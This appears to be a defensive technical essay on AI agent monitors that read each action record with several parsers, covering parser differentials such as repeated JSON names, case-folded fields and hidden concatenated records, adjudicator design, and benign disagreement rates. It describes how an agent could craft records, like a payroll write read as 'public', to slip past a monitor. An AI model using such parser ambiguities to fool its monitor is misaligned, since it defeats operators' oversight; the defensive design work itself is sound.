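# What an AI monitor should do when its redundant parsers disagree

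## Why a monitor reads the same record with several parsers

An AI monitor is a program that watches an AI system's behavior and raises an alarm or intervenes when it detects something its operators want to prevent. Operators mostly use monitors on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or sending requests over a network. The monitor observes these steps indirectly, through a stream of records that the watched system sends it. Each record is one unit of data, such as one logged action. The record of a file copy might hold the action's name, the file's name, the time, and whether the copy succeeded.

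A monitor receives each record as a row of bytes, and a parser turns those bytes into structured fields or rejects them. A parser's result for one record is its reading, which can be a set of field values, a rejection, or a failure to finish, as when the parser crashes or runs out of time. All later steps depend on the reading. Suppose the operators have a rule that no agent may write to the payroll folder. Before the monitor can apply the rule, the parser has to find where the folder's name begins and ends in the bytes. If the parser returns "public" where the agent wrote to "payroll", the monitor lets the write pass, however well the operators drafted the rule. Working out what a record contains is a separate problem from judging whether the conduct in it is acceptable.

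### Exposure to the sender

The parser is the first part of the monitor to handle what the watched system wrote. It has to handle all of it, and it cannot assume, as later code can, that a length is a positive number or that the end of a name has already been found. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) traces attacks through input to a single pattern, in which a program processes invalid input that it should have rejected. The program then enters states that its designers did not foresee. An attacker who chooses the bytes well can steer it through those states, so the input acts as a program that runs on fragments of the receiving code.

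Momot and colleagues also reviewed 47 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, from January 2015 to June 2016. They estimate that 35 of them (74.5%) would not have arisen if the library's design had avoided a short list of bad habits in handling input. Most of the other 12 involved cryptography itself or concurrent operations. This estimate comes from advocates of the remedy and covers only one library, and we can infer little about monitors from it. Still, input handling seems to have caused more trouble than cryptography did, even in a cryptography library.

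A monitor's parser is in a worse position than most parsers because its input comes from the system being monitored. Even when ordinary logging software assembles the record, the AI system chooses many of the strings in it, such as file names, commands, and message text.

### A repeated field

Two parsers can also differ when neither contains a mistake. JSON is a text format that stores data as names with values, and Tsai, Martí and colleagues (2025), in *A new experimental Go API for JSON*, call it the most popular data format on the internet. Suppose that an agent copies a file, and that two layers of its logging software each write a status into the same record:

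`{"action": "copy", "file": "report.txt", "status": "started", "status": "finished"}`

The record is harmless, and a person can guess what happened, but a parser usually keeps only one value for "status". One parser keeps the first value and returns "started", while another keeps the last and returns "finished". Whether the monitor counts the copy as complete therefore depends on which parser the designer installed.

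The JSON standard does not settle which value is right when a name repeats. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines an object (the part between the braces) as an unordered collection of names and values, which gives no reason to prefer the earlier value or the later one. It recommends unique names but does not require them. *duplicate names in json* quotes its warning that software receiving repeated names behaves in an "unpredictable" way, since many programs report only the last pair while others report an error. ECMA-404, a related standard, expressly allows names to repeat. Fótyék (2025), in *RFC Errata*, reported this mismatch as a mistake, and the reviewer rejected the report a day later.

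The people who maintain the standard also knew about the gap. *Questions regarding duplicate names*, a message on the mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the standard, summarizes an earlier debate. Participants agreed that parsers must handle repeated names somehow, but they had no consensus on how. The usual candidates were to report an error, return the last value, or return all the values. Existing programs already differed. In ECMAScript, the specification behind JavaScript, a later value overwrites an earlier one, according to the clause in *JSON Lesson* (2013). The MySQL database still kept the first value when Hatlen (2017), in *Bug #86866 Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, asked its developers to keep the last one instead.

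In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (2023), Ali and Smith call any case in which two or more parsers interpret the same input differently a parser differential, and they include the repeated JSON name as an example. They blame the specification, which allows repeated names but sets no order of precedence. On their account it also requires parsers to accept all valid text, so a parser that rejects the record above arguably violates the specification. Their survey includes a similar example from web addresses. Given an address that contains both `foo=1` and `foo=123`, Go's HTTP package returns the first value and the Django web framework returns the last. Both projects document their behaviour, so neither result is a bug.

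Other cases among the survey's 18 examples do come from mistakes. Android phones used one program to verify the signature on an app package and another to extract the files. The verifier treated a 16-bit length as a signed number, so a very large length became negative and the verifier looked for the file's data in the wrong place. It verified harmless bytes while the extractor took out malicious ones. In a web shop from 2000, one layer of the software approved a file name because it ended in "html", while the layer beneath stopped reading at a zero byte in the middle of the name and opened a forbidden file.

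In a flaw at GitLab, a code-hosting service, the front and back servers saw the same headers in a request, but only the back server applied one that changed the request's type. Comparing the two sets of fields would not have revealed the flaw. Ali and Smith picked bugs whose cause they could establish from public information, and they do not claim to be exhaustive, so the examples show that each mechanism exists but not how common it is.

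### Several parsers and an adjudicator

These cases might seem to count against adding parsers on purpose. Momot and colleagues observe that most systems already contain more than one parser for the same protocol, and that correctness, and often security, depends on all of them giving equivalent results. The eventual fix for the Android flaws included using the same parser throughout to handle the package.

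In Android, the verifier and the installer each acted on its own reading, and nothing compared the two. In a monitor with redundant parsers, each parser reads every record and another component compares the results before the monitor acts, so a difference that an attacker could have exploited in Android serves as a warning. With a single parser, there would be no differences to detect, and the monitor would lose its only sign that a reading is false. Designers therefore commission parsers that are as independent as possible, from separate programmers and preferably in separate languages with separate libraries, hoping that a flaw in one parser will not recur in the others.

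Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor receives 1,000,000 records a day and that each of its three parsers misreads one record in 100,000. With only one of these parsers, the monitor would act on ten false readings a day without detecting them. With all three, and if their errors are independent, one parser would disagree with the other two on about thirty records a day. The monitor could detect these disagreements, but someone would have to deal with them. Two parsers would misread the same record only about once in nine years (three pairs of parsers, each with a chance of one in ten billion per record). That estimate depends on the errors being independent, which they may well not be if all the programmers worked from the same ambiguous specification.

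A million records a day is a modest load by current standards. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on the use of AI agents in its own research. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and that month it handled more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

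That is over 32 million decisions a day, or roughly a thousand for each agent at work. If each decision produces one record, the three-parser monitor above would be watching somewhat more than 900 agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that a second system, which examines activity afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person. All these figures concern judgements about conduct. Neither report describes how Anthropic's monitors parse their input, so only the volumes can be compared.

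The component that takes all the readings of a record and decides what the monitor does with it is the adjudicator. While the readings match, it has little to do. When they differ, four basic responses are open to it:

- It can discard the record, and the monitor carries on without it.
- It can fail closed, which means that the monitor withholds permission or stops the activity until someone settles the matter.
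- It can escalate the record to a human, who examines the raw bytes and decides.
- It can trust the majority and adopt the reading that most of the parsers share.

These options have different results even for the harmless record of the file copy. If the first parser returns "started", the second returns "finished", and the third rejects the record because of the repeated name, there is no majority to trust. Discarding the record may lose the monitor's only trace of the copy, and failing closed halts the agent because of a quirk in its logging software. A human would settle the case in a minute, but human review is practical only if such cases are rare.

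If the third parser also keeps the last value, the majority reading is "finished", which happens to be true. But the parsers agree because two programmers chose to handle repeated names the same way. If the logging software had written the two statuses in the opposite order, the same majority would have been wrong.

### What a one-way link changes

Unlike ordinary computers, some monitors can't request a message again when they can't read it, because they receive records through a one-way link, which carries data from the watched system to the monitor but not back. Engineers can enforce this in hardware, for example with an optical fibre that has a light source only at the sender's end and a detector only at the receiver's. The link therefore can't reveal to the watched system which of its records have raised an alarm. It also limits the damage if a crafted record takes control of a parser,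 because the parser can't send anything back over the link.

Designers can make up for part of the loss in advance. The sender can number its records so that the monitor can detect missing ones, attach a checksum (a short number computed from the bytes) so that the monitor can detect damage in transit, and send every record twice. These measures help with a faulty connection but not with the file-copy record that has two statuses. Both transmissions of that record contain the same two statuses, so the parsers will disagree about them in the same way. The monitor also cannot ask the sender which value it meant, so the adjudicator has to decide from the bytes it has and any evidence in other records.

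The link also carries no command to stop, so a monitor that fails closed needs a separate channel, such as a switch that cuts the agent's network access or a gate that holds each action until the monitor releases it. Anthropic's screening before execution is such a gate. A monitor that only receives a log may not learn of an action until it is over, when it can prevent only later actions. The separate channel also partly undoes the secrecy of the link, because an agent that is stopped just after sending an odd record has some evidence that the record was the reason.

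## What counts as a disagreement between parsers

Whether two readings of a record differ depends partly on how the monitor compares them. Two parsers may return the same time in different formats, or 17-digit account numbers that differ only in the last digit. So before choosing a response, a designer needs to identify how readings can differ and set a rule for when to treat them as equal.

### Four kinds of disagreement

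The definitions are simplest for a pair of parsers, A and B. In an accept-reject disagreement, A returns field values and B rejects the record:

`{"action": "read", "file": "notes.txt",}`

JSON's grammar does not allow the trailing comma. Parser B enforces the grammar, while parser A skips the comma and returns both fields. A disagreement like this suggests that the two programmers drew the line between valid and invalid records in different places. The disagreement alone does not show that the record is invalid. For example, according to the table in Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), Go's original JSON package accepts an object that repeats a name and keeps the last value, while version 2 rejects it, even though the JSON standard permits such objects.

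In a value disagreement, both parsers accept the record but return different values for the same field:

`{"action": "read", "file": "notes.txt", "File": "payroll.txt"}`

Go's original JSON package ignores case in field names, but version 2 does not. A parser built on the original therefore treats "file" and "File" as one field and returns "payroll.txt", while one built on version 2 returns "notes.txt". Parsers can also disagree about numbers. *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 12345678901234567, which one parser may return unchanged, another may round to 1.234567890123457e16, and a third may return as 4294967296. Disagreements about values usually come from differing conventions or number formats. The parsers report no error, and each reading looks normal by itself.

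In a failure disagreement, A returns field values or a rejection, while B crashes or runs out of time. Suppose the value of "file" is a list nested 100,000 levels deep. If B calls itself once for each level, it may exhaust its memory, while A counts the levels and rejects the record at a fixed limit. The JSON standard is unclear about how parsers should handle such depth (seriot.ch, 2016). Long numbers can also stall a parser. A poster by HAIC (2026), a Finnish cybersecurity institute, reports that tests of 41 JSON parsers uncovered an inefficient number-parsing algorithm in a web server, which an attacker could use to make the server unavailable.

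If B fails to finish, that suggests a fault in how it uses memory or time, more than a different way of interpreting the format. A busy machine can also cause a timeout. The monitor can't request the record again over a one-way link, but it can rerun B on the bytes it already has. If B then finishes, load probably caused the failure, but if it crashes at the same point, it probably has a defect. The monitor loses this evidence if the software around the parser reports every crash as an ordinary rejection, which is easy to do by accident.

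In a partial-reading disagreement, both parsers report success, but A returns only part of what B returns:

`{"action": "read", "file": "notes.txt"}{"action": "delete", "file": "notes.txt"}`

If parser A stops at the first closing brace and returns a harmless read, while parser B continues and also returns the deletion, they disagree about where the record ends. A parser may also drop fields because its programmer worked from an older list of names. Trail of Bits found that all four Go parsers in its table accept unknown fields by default. The adjudicator can easily mistake a partial reading for a complete one. It helps to require each parser to return the number of bytes it consumed and the names of any fields it skipped, along with the fields it read.

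With three parsers, one record can produce several kinds of disagreement. If one parser reads the file-copy record with two statuses as "started", another reads it as "finished" and the third rejects it, the first two have a value disagreement, and each has an accept-reject disagreement with the third.

### From voter to adjudicator

The research on combining such results comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and another component, usually a voter, combines their outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe a voter that collects the outputs and, if they are not identical, treats the majority output as correct.

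Di Giandomenico and Strigini (1990), in *Adjudicators for Diverse-Redundant Components*, treat the problem more broadly, as deriving a single correct result from the several that a redundant component produces. They call the mechanism that does this an adjudicator, "a concept more general than a voter", because it may use what its designers know about how each program fails as well as the number of matching results. The paper examines how to use such knowledge well, up to an optimal adjudicator. Chiaradonna (1995), in *Rational design of Multiple-Redundant systems*, extends the analysis to the history of agreement and disagreement, which can justify removing a program that seems to have failed permanently.

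A monitor needs a still broader definition of disagreement. Its adjudicator can discard the record, stop the agent or call a human instead of producing a reading.

Boiten (2015), in *Diversity and Adjudication*, makes these differences exact. He writes [a, b, c] for the outcome when three programs return a, b and c, and sets out four properties that an adjudicator might have:

- Unanimity: [a, a, a] = a.
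- Majority: [a, a, b] = a.
- Permutation: the order of the three results makes no difference.
- Choice: [a, b, c] is always one of a, b and c.

A majority voter satisfies the first three properties, but they don't define its output when all three results differ. The choice property would require the voter to pick one. Boiten doubts that this suits dependable systems, because the voter would silently return one of three answers when at least two are wrong. He proposes an explicit error value instead. In a monitor, that value would trigger the other responses, such as failing closed or escalation.

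Other adjudicators break the majority property on purpose. Boiten gives the example of a doctoral thesis examination, where the candidate passes only if every examiner agrees. A monitor could likewise permit an action only if it is permissible on every parser's reading. One unfavourable reading would then block the action even if two others were favourable.

Another operator in Boiten's paper ignores programs that have detectably failed and returns a value only if all the remaining results match. Suppose that two parsers reject a record and the third returns "public" for the folder. If the designer treats a rejection as a result, the majority result is rejection, but if the designer treats it as a failure, this operator returns "public" based on one parser. The designer must therefore decide in advance whether a rejection counts as evidence about the record or as a missing answer. Treating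 it as evidence seems safer for a monitor, since a strict parser may be the only one that has detected a problem.

Boiten looked for properties that every reasonable adjudicator shares and was left with only permutation, which means that reordering the parsers' readings doesn't change the result. Even permutation excludes useful designs. If parser A misreads one record in a million and parser C one in a thousand, an adjudicator that gives A more weight has to know which parser returned which reading.

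The choice property also raises the question of what unit the adjudicator works on. Suppose that three parsers return these readings of one record:

| Parser | Action | Folder | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | read | payroll | done |
| B | write | public | done |
| C | write | payroll | failed |

No two parsers returned the same record, so a vote on whole records has no majority. A vote on each field separately returns "write", "payroll" and "done", a combination that no parser returned. This composite is correct if each parser made one unrelated error, but it may describe an event that never occurred if the parsers divided the bytes into fields differently. Voting on whole records at least shows that something is wrong.

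### Rules for comparing readings

All of these operators need a test for whether two results are equal. Parsers written in different languages store their results in different internal structures, which a monitor cannot compare directly. Möller and colleagues, who built a tool to find differences between JSON parsers, had each parser write its result back out as JSON and compared the output. They found this more informative than comparing only whether each parser accepted the input. However, an error in the code that writes the JSON will look like an error in the parser.

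The simplest rule is byte equality, which treats two parsers' outputs as equal only if every byte matches. A looser rule converts each output to a canonical form, a single standard way of writing the same content, and then compares the bytes. The monitor does this conversion after parsing, which is different from requiring the sender to use a canonical form. A third rule treats numbers as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. A fourth compares only the fields that affect the monitor's judgement.

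Whether two readings count as a disagreement depends on the rule for comparing them. A good rule would treat the timestamps `2026-10-07T14:00:00+02:00` and `2026-10-07T12:00:00Z` as equal, because they are the same moment in two time zones. It would treat the account numbers 12345678901234567 and 12345678901234568 as different. The second is the nearest value to the first that the common 64-bit floating-point format can hold. If a deletion record omits the field "recursive", and the specification says that an omitted field means "false", the rule would treat a parser that returns no such field as agreeing with one that returns "false".

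| Rule | Timestamp | Account number | Omitted field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte equality | different (false alarm) | different (correct) | different (false alarm) |
| Canonical form | equal, if the converter puts all times in one zone | different, if the converter keeps every digit | equal, if the converter fills in defaults |
| Tolerance of one second, or one part in a billion | equal, once both are in one zone | equal (missed) | does not apply |
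| Relevant fields only, where the rules mention only accounts | not compared | depends on the rule used for the number | not compared |

Comparing the parsers' outputs byte for byte catches every difference, but it also flags a disagreement when parsers write the same content in different ways. JSON allows many such variations. For example, Möller and colleagues point out that `{"a":1, "\u0062":2}` and `{"b":2, "\u0061":1}` mean the same thing, because field order doesn't matter and `\u0062` and `\u0061` are escape codes for b and a. A monitor that failed closed on every such pair would stop agents even when its parsers agreed on the content.

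A canonical form removes these false alarms, and for most records it is the best starting point. But the converter has to interpret the readings, so it is a kind of parser too. If it stores all numbers in the 64-bit floating-point format, it turns the exact account number into 12345678901234568 and erases the difference the monitor needed to detect. Möller and colleagues call direct conversion a "chicken-or-the-egg problem" because it already requires an error-free parser. They instead let several parsers act as converters. Each converter processes all the outputs and reports whether they match, and the tool records a difference if more than half of the converters report one.

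This takes a lot of computation, so they first ran one converter on each input, rotating through the parsers, and ran the others only if it found a difference. Missing some differences was acceptable because the same discrepancy tends to recur in testing. The shortcut is riskier for a monitor, because a single missed record may be an important one.

Tolerances suit measured quantities such as temperature or duration, but not identifiers, where a close value is as wrong as any other wrong value. Even for times, a tolerance can hide a disagreement about which event came first. If an order at 12:00:00.4 withdraws an agent's permission to write, and the agent writes a file at 12:00:00.7, a parser that drops fractions of a second from the write's time will put the write at 12:00:00, before the order. A one-second tolerance treats the two parsers' times for the write as equal, although the write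 was permitted at one time and forbidden at the other.

A tolerance can also make it unclear which parsers form a majority. Suppose three parsers return durations of 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8 seconds, and the tolerance is half a second. The second matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match each other. This can't happen with strict equality, because two values that both equal a third must equal each other. The adjudicator therefore needs the results of all the pairwise comparisons, which *Scheme for Comparing Results of Diverse* calls the "comparison syndrome". If it compares each duration only with the first parser's, the outcome will depend on which parser comes first.

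Comparing only relevant fields leaves fewer disagreements to resolve, but it can also hide parser errors. Any step that maps different values to the same value can create agreement, as Boiten's algebra shows. The results −2, 2 and 3 have no majority, but their squares, 4, 4 and 9, do. Judging whether an action is permissible is also such a step. If one parser returns "public" and another returns "shared", and agents may write to both folders, the judgements match even though at least one parser probably misread the folder's name. The monitor would act correctly on this record but miss a warning about a parser that may fail on the next one. The set of relevant fields also changes whenever the operators change their rules. A reasonable compromise is to act on disagreements in relevant fields and log the others.

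Any comparison rule can be implemented incorrectly. A security review for the IETF warned that software that compares field names without decoding their backslash codes could let an attacker insert unchecked data into a trusted structure. Comparison within a tolerance is also harder to program than it looks. Dyalog, which makes a programming language with a built-in tolerance, notes that at its default setting, at most about 180 numbers count as equal to a typical floating-point number. An inaccurate test errs only at the edge of that narrow band, so the slightest change in the values makes the error disappear, which makes its cause hard to find.

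A faulty comparator is worse than a faulty parser in one respect, because every reading passes through it and the monitor has no second comparator to check it against. Boiten makes the same point about adjudicators in general, arguing that complex ones may defeat the purpose of having several programs because they can fail too. This favours a short comparator with few special cases, even if it reports somewhat more disagreements.

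### Correct programs that disagree

No comparison rule can remove every disagreement between correct programs. *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) identifies one cause, which arises when a specification requires each program to compare a computed number with a threshold.

Suppose a record lists ten transfers of 0.1 gigabytes each, and the specification tells parsers to return the label "large" if the total exceeds 1 gigabyte and "small" otherwise. One parser adds the ten amounts and another multiplies 0.1 by ten. Computers store 0.1 only approximately, so the two methods can give different totals. *Comparing floating point numbers 2012 edition* (2012) reports a result of 1.000000119 for repeated addition and exactly 1 for one form of multiplication. With these totals, the first parser returns "large" and the second returns "small".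 The totals differ by about one part in eight million, so a tolerance of one part in a million would treat them as equal, but the comparator receives only the opposite labels. Exact arithmetic gives "small", but both parsers follow the specification, which does not define the arithmetic down to the last bit.

A second threshold can split the programs further. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of a textbook on software fault tolerance, describes three programs that reach a first threshold with slightly different values. Two fall on one side and the third on the other. The two that agreed then fall on opposite sides of a second threshold. All three return different but acceptable results, so the voter finds no majority. A system of fault-free programs can therefore fail where a single program would have worked.

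Parsers can still disagree if each one rounds its total before the comparison. Rounding to three decimals fixes the example above, but 1.0004999 then becomes 1.000 and 1.0005001 becomes 1.001. Brilliant and colleagues proved that no rounding rule can solve this problem if the programs do not communicate. With whole numbers, for example, if any two neighbours must round to the same value, then 1 and 2 must share a value, so must 2 and 3, and so on. The only rule that meets this requirement gives every number the same value, which makes the comparison useless.

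One practical proposal is for each program to send a warning when its value falls close to a threshold, so that the voter can ignore that result. The voter cannot distinguish a close comparison from a failed program, so that record has less protection against faults. If every program reports a close comparison, the voter has no results left to compare.

The damage lasts longer if the programs' earlier decisions affect later ones. In the chapter's example, one program marks a sensor as failed and stops using it while the others keep using it, and the programs may never agree again. A parser could cause the same problem if it guessed the format version from an early record and kept to that guess. Resetting each parser before every record limits a disagreement to the record that caused it, but this is impossible for formats in which one record depends on the previous one.

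Monitors can avoid most of this because parsing requires little arithmetic. The parsers can return the ten amounts exactly as they appear in the record, the adjudicator can compare them, and one later program can add them up and apply the limit. The parsers' specification should therefore contain as few thresholds as possible.

Close comparisons are one source of what researchers call multiple correct results. *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications* (Pullum, 1993) lists two others, the limited precision of computer arithmetic and problems that have several solutions. For example, the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the solutions 2 and 3, so one program may return 2 and another 3, and both are right. A voter that treats the difference as a fault will reject correct answers.

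The repeated JSON name resembles this case, since the standard does not settle whether the first or last value counts. Bishop Fox, a security company, notes that the guidance also leaves the representation of numbers open. Both solutions of the equation are true, so a program that needs any solution can take either. But when the monitor has to act, the adjudicator can't treat two permitted readings of a record as interchangeable, because a record describes an event. If one reading has the agent writing to "public" and the other to "payroll", at most one matches what the agent did to that file.

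### What a disagreement or an agreement shows

Boiten starts by assuming that if several deterministic programs return different outcomes, at least one has a fault. This is too strong for parsers, which can return different results that are all correct. If the comparator works properly, a disagreement shows that at least one parser erred or that the specification permits more than one reading. To find out which, someone has to check the raw bytes against the specification, and sometimes even that doesn't settle it. Jake Miller, who led Bishop Fox's tests of 49 JSON parsers, told PortSwigger that apart from crashes, the risky behaviours he found were harmless within a single parser, so nobody could class them as vulnerabilities of that parser.

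Parsers can agree and still be wrong. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) distinguishes agreement from correctness and shows that the difference between them depends on the number of possible outputs. If there are only two, such as accept and reject, any two programs that are both wrong must agree. If there are r possible outputs, only one is correct, and errors are independent and spread evenly over the rest, two wrong programs agree with probability 1/(r − 1), which is one in ten for 11 outputs and one in a thousand for 1,001.

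This is a reason to compare full field values and not just acceptance, because errors can then differ in more ways. But the calculation is optimistic. McAllister and colleagues warn that a single prominent fault can make most wrong answers the same, so that even a large set of possible outputs behaves like a small one. A behavior the parsers share, such as keeping the last of two repeated values, would have that effect, and a shared specification might too. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people often raise this last possibility, but its author knows of no published study that tests it.

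## How often parsers disagree on harmless input

Any response to a disagreement is practical if disagreements are rare. Stopping the agent each time would be practical with one false alarm a month, but not with one a minute. The designer therefore needs to estimate the benign disagreement rate, which is the share of harmless records on which the parsers disagree. Harmless records include those malformed by accident. For example, if a bug in logging software adds a stray comma and the parsers disagree about it, that record counts toward the rate.

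How often parsers disagree on harmless input depends on the format, the parsers and the comparison rule, so a rate measured on one system doesn't apply to another. Measured rates on real files range from a few hundredths of a percent to about 82%.

### Five PDF parsers on government documents

*Topological Differential Testing* (Ambrose, Robinson et al., 2020) ran five PDF parsers on the PDF files in Govdocs1, a public collection of files from US government websites. The goal was to infer the rules that PDF files follow in practice from what existing parsers accept. Nobody checked each file for malice, but these are ordinary documents, so presumably nearly all are harmless.

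The researchers reduced each reading to "accept" or "reject". They counted a parser as rejecting a file if it wrote anything to its error output, even a warning.

| Parser | Share of files accepted |
|---|---|
| caradoc | 21.1% |
| poppler_pdfinfo | 94.9% |
| mutool | 96.9% |
| pdfminer_dumppdf | 98.8% |
| pdftools_pdfparser | 99.2% |

Caradoc accepts so few files because it is a validator and checks them strictly against the format's rules. The other four are much more permissive.

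A diagram in the paper shows how many files each combination of parsers accepted. The counts add up to 231,228, which fits the acceptance rates in the table. All five parsers accepted 42,075 files (18.2%), so they disagreed on about 82%. Most of the disagreement comes from caradoc, which rejected 172,796 files that the other four accepted. Those four permissive parsers all accepted 214,871 files (92.9%) and disagreed on about 7%. Removing poppler as well would have cut the disagreement to about 4%.

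If a monitor treats anything short of unanimity as a disagreement, adding a parser can never lower the rate of disagreement on harmless input, and one strict parser can multiply it. Caradoc's rejections would be useless as alarms on these files because it rejected four in five of them. A strict parser can also accept files that others reject. Caradoc accepted about 6,700 files that at least one permissive parser rejected.

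The researchers' definition of rejection inflates the rates. They examined 261 files counted as accepted only by pdftools and found that other parsers had in fact accepted 212 of them despite printing errors. Of the others, one was not a PDF file, six crashed a parser, and the rest contained malformed objects. A monitor should therefore record whether a parser returned a result separately from whether it printed a warning.

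On the other hand, comparing only whether parsers accept a document misses cases where they accept it but read different values. The 7% could therefore be too high or too low for a monitor that compares full readings. I would treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate for messy documents.

Ambrose and colleagues also tested whether rejections could identify bad files. An independent team supplied 120 PDF files for an exercise in SafeDocs, a program on document formats run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team had designed most of the files to break the format's rules, and it judged 82 of them non-compliant. The researchers left out pdftools and flagged every file that at least two of the other four parsers rejected. This rule flagged 97% of the non-compliant files (recall), and 92% of the files it flagged were non-compliant (precision).

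Going by these percentages, the rule flagged about 80 of the 82 bad files and about 7 of the 38 good ones, a false alarm rate of roughly 18%. Its precision was high largely because two thirds of the files were bad. Based on the counts in the diagram, the same rule would flag about 11,000 files in Govdocs1, or nearly 5%.

### Formats that software writes

Many different programs produce PDF files, and permissive parsers try to repair damaged files. Ambrose and colleagues suggest that the files causing the most disagreement are those that different developers' parsers repair in slightly different ways. Log records should cause fewer disagreements because a few programs write them all, following one pattern.

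The format also affects how often parsers disagree. According to *Reading Between the Curly Braces* (2026), a strict, small and uniform syntax makes parsing more reliable, while flexible syntax and differences between versions make a format harder to predict. For example, version 1.1 of YAML, a common format for configuration files, treats the unquoted word `yes` as the logical value "true" instead of text. If an agent's log contains the harmless record `reply: yes`, a parser that follows this rule will return a different value from one that doesn't.

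Digital certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, are more like log records than PDF files are, because software writes them in a fixed binary format. *ParsEval* (Tatschner, Peters and colleagues, 2024) tested six widely used libraries on 186,576,846 certificates from an internet-wide collection. It called only the libraries' parsing functions and did not check whether the certificates should be trusted.

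| Library | Certificates rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 4,803 | 0.003% |
| cryptography (Python) | 21,492 | 0.01% |
| GnuTLS | 28,875 | 0.02% |
| Go standard library | 51,181 | 0.03% |
| wolfSSL and Mbed TLS | about 24 million each | about 13% |

These are rejection rates for each library. The paper gives no overall disagreement rate, but the counts set limits on it. Go's library rejected 46,378 more certificates than OpenSSL, so the two must have disagreed on at least that many. The first four libraries' rejections add up to 106,351, so they can't have disagreed on more certificates than that. A monitor with these four parsers would therefore have a benign disagreement rate between 0.025% and 0.057% if it compared only whether each parser accepted a certificate. Adding wolfSSL or Mbed TLS would raise the rate to about 13%. Tatschner and colleagues conclude that these two libraries'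 parsers don't handle every case they should.

Some of the disagreements had simple causes. Go's library alone rejected 5,025 certificates over the web addresses in them, apparently because the other libraries don't check those addresses. That check accounts for about a tenth of Go's rejections. Another 160 certificates had a version number that the researchers considered invalid. GnuTLS and OpenSSL, which don't check the number, accepted them, while the other four libraries rejected them. A designer who finds such a cause can often remove a group of disagreements at once.

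Updating a parser can also change the rate. Between the two versions of wolfSSL in the study, rejections rose by 366,035, about 0.2% of all the certificates. That increase alone is several times the benign rate of the four more permissive libraries. A monitor's operators would need to remeasure the rate after each update, before the new parser can trigger any response.

Parsers that rarely disagree can still be wrong. *Systematic Parsing of X.509* (2018) reports that existing libraries accepted 20.2% to 30.3% of certificates with invalid syntax, even on the count most favorable to the libraries. Some of the agreement between certificate parsers may come from accepting the same invalid certificates.

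Most published tests of JSON parsers use files that researchers chose because they were likely to cause trouble. In *The Behavioral Diversity of Java JSON Libraries* (2021), Harrand, Durieux and colleagues ran 20 libraries on 473 files, some well-formed and some not. *Large Language Models Based JSON Parser Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2024) reports that they found remarkably diverse behavior on ill-formed files and on corner cases such as large numbers and duplicate data. It adds that parsers can vary even in how they handle null values, which are common in ordinary records. Because the researchers decided how many difficult files to include, the share of test files that cause a disagreement doesn't measure how often parsers disagree on harmless input.

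*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) reports that no two parsers disagreed on benign test inputs for the calls that AI agents make to external tools. However, when a call omitted an optional field, the arguments differed if one component filled in defaults and another did not.

When engineers run several versions of a whole web service side by side, the responses can vary with load, timing and user activity even if every version works correctly. The engineers therefore have to specify the expected differences in advance or compare only stable features. Parsers avoid most of this variation because they all read the same stored bytes. Unless a parser runs out of time or memory, it should return the same reading every time the monitor runs it.

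### Measuring the rate for one monitor

No one seems to have published how often parsers disagree on harmless logs from AI agents, so designers will have to measure the rate themselves. They can run the parsers on records from routine work for a while and count the disagreements without acting on them.

Even if parsers never disagree in a sample, the true rate of disagreement may be above zero. If that rate is b, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent records is (1 − b)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when b is about 3/n. A designer therefore needs about 30,000 records without a disagreement to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, and about 3,000,000 to show that it is below one in a million. A monitor that receives a million records a day would take about three days to collect that many.

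Real records are not independent, so these sample sizes are too small. Suppose a backup tool writes file sizes as very long numbers and one parser rounds them. Every record from that tool will cause a disagreement, perhaps 5,000 in one night, while records from other tools cause none. If the trial ends before the backup tool runs, the designer will measure a rate of zero. The trial should therefore cover every tool the agents may use, and the designer should count distinct causes of disagreement as well as records.

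### From a disagreement to a suspicion

Even a low benign rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones, because hostile records are presumably much rarer than harmless ones. Suppose that a monitor receives 1,000,000 records a day, and that one of them is hostile, meaning that the agent wrote it to mislead the monitor. Suppose also that the parsers disagree on 90% of hostile records. Let h be the share of records that are hostile, q the share of hostile records that cause a disagreement, and b the benign disagreement rate. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a disagreement comes from a hostile record is:

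`h × q / (h × q + (1 − h) × b)`

If the parsers disagree on 0.01% of harmless records, those records cause about 100 disagreements a day, and the hostile record causes 0.9 on average. The probability that a given disagreement comes from the hostile record is therefore 0.9/100.9, or about 0.9%. At the 7% rate of the four permissive PDF parsers, harmless records cause about 70,000 false alarms a day, and the probability falls to about 0.0013%, or one in 78,000.

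| Benign rate | False alarms a day | Probability that a disagreement is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 70,000 | 0.0013% |
| 0.03% | 300 | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 47% |

The second row is close to what the four more permissive certificate libraries might achieve. People might be able to check 300 alarms a day, depending on how many reviewers there are and how long each alarm takes, but they could not check 70,000.

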